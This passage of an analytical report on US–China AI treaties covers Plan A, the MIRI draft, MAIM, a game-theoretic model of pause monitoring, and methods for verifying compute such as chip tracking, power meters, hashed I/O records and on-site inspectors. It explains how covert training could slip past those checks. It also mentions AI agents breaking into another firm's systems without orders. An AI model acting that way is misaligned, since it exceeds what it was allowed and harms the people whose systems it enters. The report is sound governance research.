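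In the main trade, the United States would share its algorithms with China, and the deal would lock in some of America's large lead in compute. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Chinese companies could then copy American methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. He has no strong opinion on the exact terms and leaves them to "horse trading".

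A deal that lasted several years would create a new danger, because both countries would keep building data centres. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is a year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal collapsed in 2033. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. The chips in them could require a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking the other's territory. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

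They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, and according to 80,000 Hours they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* quotes a range of 3 to 15% from individual authors, and their estimated 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of the odds of adoption, which may explain the difference. Together, these figures imply a 2 to 10% chance that governments adopt the plan and that it is still working well a decade later. Kokotajlo also sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, but thinks every alternative is worse.

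### Whether any bargain would satisfy both sides

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a deal both sides would accept. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should lead. Plan A gives China access to American methods and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks would make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

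Good inspectors would not solve this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the two countries are dividing 100 units of future power. Washington expects to end up with 80 after a race, while Beijing expects to end up with 50, because each is confident about its own prospects. Each puts the danger and expense of racing at 10 units. Washington will refuse any deal that gives it less than 70, and Beijing any that gives it less than 40. These minimums add up to 110, so no division can satisfy both.

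If a frightening incident raised each side's estimate of the danger to 20, the minimums would fall to 60 and 30. Any deal that gave the United States between 60 and 70 would then satisfy both sides. Only a change in what the two sides expect or fear could make that deal possible. Verification could then protect it from secret cheating.

Plan A depends on such a change. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to become interested if they see more alarming incidents, or if they realise that American compute will keep them behind. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposes their research and limits their military.

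Kokotajlo answers complaints about the terms by saying that negotiators can change them, so if the plan seems too generous to China, the United States can ask for more in return. Plan A therefore does contain a trade, and Friedman goes slightly too far in claiming that it avoids the bargain. But the authors have not shown that any version of the trade would satisfy both governments, and negotiators in 1922 and 1972 spent much of their time arguing over such terms.

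Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each country will gain the other's strengths. In it, the US government suddenly directs private industry as China's does, and the Chinese government becomes as open to outside auditors as American institutions are. He would begin with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited inspections of civilian data centres and easing some export controls in return for compliance, with Plan A as a distant possibility at the end.

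### A deal without a decision rule

Plan A also lacks a procedure for deciding what the inspected data centres may do. In the story, openness reveals a possibly unsafe training method, which the countries ban if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. In practice, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree. If they did not, they could threaten each other, and the only further option in the plan is to destroy the new data centres.

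Governments would want a better answer before they signed, because each would be giving its main rival the power to wreck a growing part of its economy. A rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, for example, Beijing might come out ahead after both sides destroyed each other's chips. Experts may also disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can show that a nuclear attack has begun. Friedman adds that data centres, unlike nuclear submarines, could not survive a first strike. In a false alarm, each side would therefore have a reason to strike before it lost the chance.

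Kokotajlo accepts that the authors "handwave" over how the negotiations would go and how much power each country would have. He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that is signed and then left alone. This would involve a good deal of consultation, even without a formal commission. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy and did not have to agree on limits to each other's strength.

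Once Plan A is in force, openness and the threat of destruction may be an improvement on an unregulated race, as a supporter could argue, but that would do little to persuade the two governments to sign. It is also hard to write a decision rule for two rivals. Either each has a veto or a third party breaks ties, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give a third party that power.

### The MIRI draft

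*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses vetoes in its draft agreement. The draft has 15 articles and limits how many operations developers may use in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
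| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation to train as the ban would allow. Within 120 days, countries would also have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips from 2022) into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach the treaty's lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one.

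Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that needed 2.7 × 10^25 three years earlier, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

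Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach by requiring companies to publish their research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that restricting what researchers can tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Neither design really solves this problem, because openness could spread a dangerous method to everyone and a research ban would be very hard to police.

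The MIRI draft offers a trade like the one Charles Evans Hughes proposed in 1921, when he asked the naval powers to stop expanding their fleets. Companies could keep running their existing models, so the United States would keep the better ones. It would give up the chance to extend its lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the draft's drawbacks. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States through new models but would gain an equal vote over the rules.

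The draft has already aged in one important respect, because it dates from a time when existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. It acknowledges that if models can do much of that research, monitors also have to control what existing models work on, which requires more intrusive checks. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that models were already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI.

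### Consultation with two vetoes

Article III creates a coalition of all the member states, which "shall provide a forum for consultation and cooperation among Parties". Its two main bodies are the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Executive Council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. The Technical Body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules, but either Council member can veto its decisions.

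Article XI covers disputes and lets any member "raise concerns regarding the implementation of this Agreement". The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining country can ask the Council for help, including an inspection of a suspected site. The Council can then order extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

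The draft's five-day timetable is much faster than that of the Standing Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year, but AI training can be faster still. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would pass the draft's upper limit in about three days. The limit is deliberately low so that crossing it would not immediately give a country a decisive advantage. Still, a government that waited the full five days could find that its rival had already completed a banned run.

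The vetoes are a bigger problem. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Inspectors would always be present at declared sites, so the veto matters most at undeclared ones, where a country attempting a breakout would probably hide its chips. Disagreement over a training run has a more cautious outcome, because the run does not start unless American and Chinese inspectors agree.

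A similar problem arises when the rules have to change quickly. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the training limits or widen the research ban. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it, so either member could restore the looser rule by doing nothing. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large enough majority can tighten limits for everyone.

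Other countries would have little say. They could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could amend the treaty without their votes. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

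The draft also allows members to use force. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. So if one great power refused an inspection, the other could fairly quickly claim a right to attack. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate if missiles hit its own territory.

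### Sabotage without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, relies on the same threat without the treaty. The idea dates from 2025 and is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attack by either side would destroy both. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would face sabotage, from quiet interference with its training runs to strikes on its data centres. Supporters argue that such sabotage is relatively easy and that the superpowers therefore already deter each other.

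Under MAIM, the rivals exchange no concessions and set up no joint institutions or procedures. Like other forms of restraint without a written agreement, it is quick to start but leaves suspicions hard to settle. For example, a satellite photograph of a data center would not show whether a very large training run was preparation for a new commercial product or for military dominance.

Accidents would be dangerous for the same reason. A training run that failed because of a software error might look like sabotage. AI agents that broke into a rival's computers without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, might look like the start of an attack. The US–China incident channel could help, provided the government receiving a warning believed it.

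*To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the AI race gives states a stronger incentive to strike first at a competitor's infrastructure, and that MAIM is an unrealistic way to deter them. It proposes instead making AI systems harder to disable. That would reduce the incentive to strike first, but if both countries protected their data centres well, neither could rely on sabotage to stop the other. Plan A would deliberately leave its new data centres vulnerable for that reason.

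MAIM is more useful as a description of what might happen without an agreement than as a substitute for one. If each side believes the other would sabotage a bid for dominance, racing becomes less attractive, and both may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. But neither side would know from the threat alone how much AI development the other will tolerate, so they would still have to bargain over the limits.

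### How a leader could make its promise credible

Plan A offers China two safeguards in case the United States gets far ahead and abandons the deal. Open research would shrink the American lead, and the threat to new data centres would remove much of what the United States could gain by breaking the deal. Scher and colleagues mention similar options outside their main text. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These devices reduce the need to trust the leader's intentions, but each side must still trust the other to use its switch only for the agreed purpose.

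The United States could also restrict its own companies before it has a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now regrets writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal. He thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already regulated its own companies. As one option, he suggests requiring leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. They now use perhaps half for research and training, so the rule would cut that compute by about 60%. He guesses that progress would slow by roughly a quarter to a half. Because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, he expects them to slow down too and catch up only a little.

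Such a rule would give Beijing some evidence of American intentions, but a later president or Congress could repeal it. Chinese officials would also need a way to check that the companies were obeying it. The rule might work better as an opening offer than as a lasting guarantee.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs before negotiating any limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would belong to the second stage, but the Cold War hotline and naval talks suggest that countries can stay at that stage for decades.

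### Lifting the limits or leaving

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the limits after years of successful research on making AI do what people intend, once experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence and governments can prevent misuse. Since both Council members would have to consent, either could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Plan A would raise its ceiling step by step, but would let the pause in the mid-2030s continue for as long as safety remained unsolved. Finke suggests leaving the rules for relaxing the limits until later. That would make the treaty quicker to sign, but the rules could become harder to agree on if one country came to think it would win a renewed race.

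A country that lost patience could leave after giving four months' notice under Finke's proposal, or 12 months' under the MIRI draft. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days, so either notice period would help only if the departing country kept to the limits throughout. A year gives the other countries more time to respond, but four months may be more realistic if, as Finke expects, members are most likely to leave because an outsider is close to building more advanced AI than theirs.

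The MIRI draft is designed to leave a country little to gain by withdrawing. Before its notice period ends, the country must destroy or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines, and other countries may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. But a government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to disarm first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

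## Monitoring an AI pause and how long it could last

If the United States and China both stopped making AI more capable, each would need to know how long it had to respond if the other secretly carried on. This response window runs from the start of such a breakout to the point at which the violator's advantage becomes decisive. The economist Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that the window shrinks as a pause goes on, even if both countries obey it, because their stocks of chips keep growing.

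### How a follower catches up

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. It advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version of the model, its speed is

a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to learn, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. The time it needs to catch up is

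T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

If learning from the leader supplies about 80% of the follower's speed, δG/a is about 4, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about twice the original lead. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as models improve, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

A pause freezes the gap between the two countries, but the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has twice the capacity of one that starts on the first day. It would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, although neither country's visible position has changed.

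### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan next works out when both countries would accept the monitoring that such a pause requires. Each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.

Suppose inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. They miss the breakout with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

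3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w.

A shorter window therefore requires a higher rate of detection. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m units, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 units it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556).

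| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, so both countries would rather race.

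If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, a cheater would not have enough of the planned 36-month pause left to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start cooperating. They could also agree to match the leader's level of safety research and check that both were doing it. This would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

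More equal rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader relies entirely on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive at the current cost. If the cost halved, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so they could at least begin a pause.

China probably falls between these cases. The follower in the main example does as much research as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute would. That is close to McGuire's estimate of China's output of AI computing power this year as a share of American firms' output. But Epoch AI's figures imply that China has received about a seventh as much new AI compute as the United States since 2022. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would fall between two of Gan's other cases, in which cooperation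 ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5.

These dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The results change greatly with the inputs. If the game uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in that group's scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts.

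Deterring a breakout is also a low standard, because the monitoring it requires would catch only 32% of breakouts in time at the start of the pause. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a breakout in time would need 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### What monitoring gives away

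Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If this harm were equivalent to using a quarter more resources, cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If it were equivalent to using three-quarters more, the countries would not start cooperating.

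Leaks could also shorten the window directly. If inspectors carried the leader's methods home, the follower would learn faster. In Gan's simplified model, each 10% change in the rate of learning changes the catch-up time by about 0.6 months.

Daley argues that a country's fear of exposing its secrets to inspectors reinforces itself. The fearful country restricts what it hands over, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the country more afraid. Better AI tools may not help, because software that can find a banned training run in a mass of data can also find other secrets there.

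The difficulty is partly political, because no technical test can determine how much doubt is acceptable. Daley cites the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a bomb test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. A seismologist could calculate these odds but could not tell a government which risk to accept. The two sides were bargaining over the number of inspections, much as the naval powers had bargained over tonnage, and they also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would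 have required inspectors.

Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but nobody knew how easily a state could use it. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Negotiators on AI would argue similarly about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability.

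Daley proposes that the two sides design equipment that reports only whether a country is complying, and that the inspected country be allowed to check what the equipment records. This would slow the spiral of doubt and demands for access but not end it, because intelligence agencies could still combine the reports with other intelligence. Nobody has yet shown that such equipment can keep a hostile state from learning more than whether the inspected country is complying.

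### Finding the chips

To monitor a pause, governments first have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies existing chips as the harder problem. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Plan A assumes that only 1.5%, or about 300,000 chips, would stay hidden. Governments may get closer to Plan A's figure because they could demand sales records that outside researchers cannot see, but the public evidence does not yet support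 that figure.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

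That is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site might also do better than the owners of those four. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to break the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within days. The draft's supporting material suggests inspecting all aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

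A cheater could also spread training across many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of small sites, each of which technicians would have to visit. Any of those technicians might report the network.

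Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. A cap would help more than its rarity suggests, because the response window in Gan's model shrinks only as research capacity grows. If the number of chips stopped growing, and better methods did not raise research capacity instead, the window would stay at 12 months for the whole pause.

### Checking what known chips are doing

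Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to find out what its chips are doing. A power meter outside the building cannot reliably show this, even though the operator cannot tamper with the chips to change the reading. The energy a calculation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can do its declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy it saves for secret work.

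Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because secret work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule they designed to fool the meter could still hide at least 41%. When they assumed that inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and added other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. Meters are therefore useful mainly alongside records of what the chips ran.

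Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how such records could work without giving away secrets:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables copy the traffic and convert it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
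4. A sealed computer re-runs that work and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was allowed.

The operator risks exposure each time it cheats because it does not know in advance which work the inspectors will pick. The design uses parts that companies can already buy and add to existing data centres. A related paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is still far from a system that has withstood a determined attack by a government.

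A simpler approach is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that such limits can restrict training while still allowing chips to answer questions. Companies could then keep serving customers during a pause, but the limits would not stop them from running small experiments within each group.

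Studies from 2024 and 2025 concluded that most technical checks were not ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that, until research made substantial progress, cheats could get around both the security features in chips and the devices attached to chips. Interviews and whistleblower protection needed much less preparation.

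The pilots suggest progress since then, but the basic position has not changed. In an overview dated 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can easily check that a building has no power. The newer tools would mainly let companies turn the machines back on, making a pause much cheaper and so easier to accept.

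### Inspectors inside the companies

Some advocates of a slowdown think governments do not need to wait for this equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, code and experiment records, and could question staff. The companies already keep most of these records for their own use. Inspectors could therefore check for violations that power meters could not detect, such as AI systems doing AI research by themselves despite a ban.

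This would probably catch most violations at the companies it covered, but it would also expose nearly everything they know. The article responds that rival states can already steal much of that knowledge, and notes that American and Russian inspectors used to count warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors did not read messages between the weapons' designers. An American company that already loses some secrets to China would still have reason to object to handing over the rest.

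Even inspectors with full access to known companies could miss research elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the new methods behind two leading models. No known method can reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail at a larger scale, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

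Researchers may be easier to find than small experiments. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview many of them, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to those who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But researchers may stay quiet out of loyalty to their team or because a government threatens their families.

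Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. An AI treaty that relied on similar inspections would need governments willing to request them.

### What a consultative body would have to do

Most proposals for monitoring AI contain little about what happens after an inspector finds something odd, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave it to others. A system that checked millions of pieces of work a day would regularly produce mismatches, some of them from software faults or a stray particle changing a bit in a chip's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if each side treated every mismatch as cheating, but putting them all down to faults would give a cheater a ready excuse.

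Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either error or malice. The Standing Consultative Commission had no power to make such a finding. It took more than three years to close the question of the Soviet control centres that looked like missile silos, longer than the pause in Gan's example.

The time a government needs to detect a breakout, discuss it and restart its own programme has to be shorter than the response window. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between the finding and the response would end cooperation at month 14.8 instead of 18.9. A two-month delay would end it at month 10.9, and with a delay of more than about five months the countries would not start cooperating. A commission that met only twice a year could take that long to start discussing the evidence.

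An AI commission would therefore need permanent staff, including engineers who could re-run disputed work within days. A workable timetable might give the operator two days to produce its records, the engineers a week to test them, and inspectors another week to reach the site. The deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft would fit this timetable, but the draft also allows a veto over inspections of suspected secret sites, which could keep inspectors out. The treaty could instead treat refusing an inspection as a violation. Daley suggests consequences that escalate from closer inspection to losing access to the other country's market, and stresses that they must begin before the banned model is finished and copied.

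A faster commission could not make up for weak detection. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout. Cutting the commission's discussion afterwards from two months to two weeks is worthwhile, but most cheaters would already have caught up by the time inspectors discovered them.

The commission would also have to shorten its deadlines for detecting a breakout as the pause went on. A one-year deadline might be good enough on the first day, but a year later, a cheater that inspectors caught after ten months would already have overtaken its rival. The commission would therefore have to review its deadlines regularly, along with its inspection methods. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts the inspection rules for chemical weapons, which have largely held since 1997, with AI capabilities, which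 change every six to 24 months.

Some of this work could begin before a treaty. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996. Daley suggests similar tests for AI, in much shorter cycles, to find out what each device detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The two governments could then negotiate from the same measurements. But if the tests showed that a shorter window required more inspections, the governments would still have to bargain over how many to allow.
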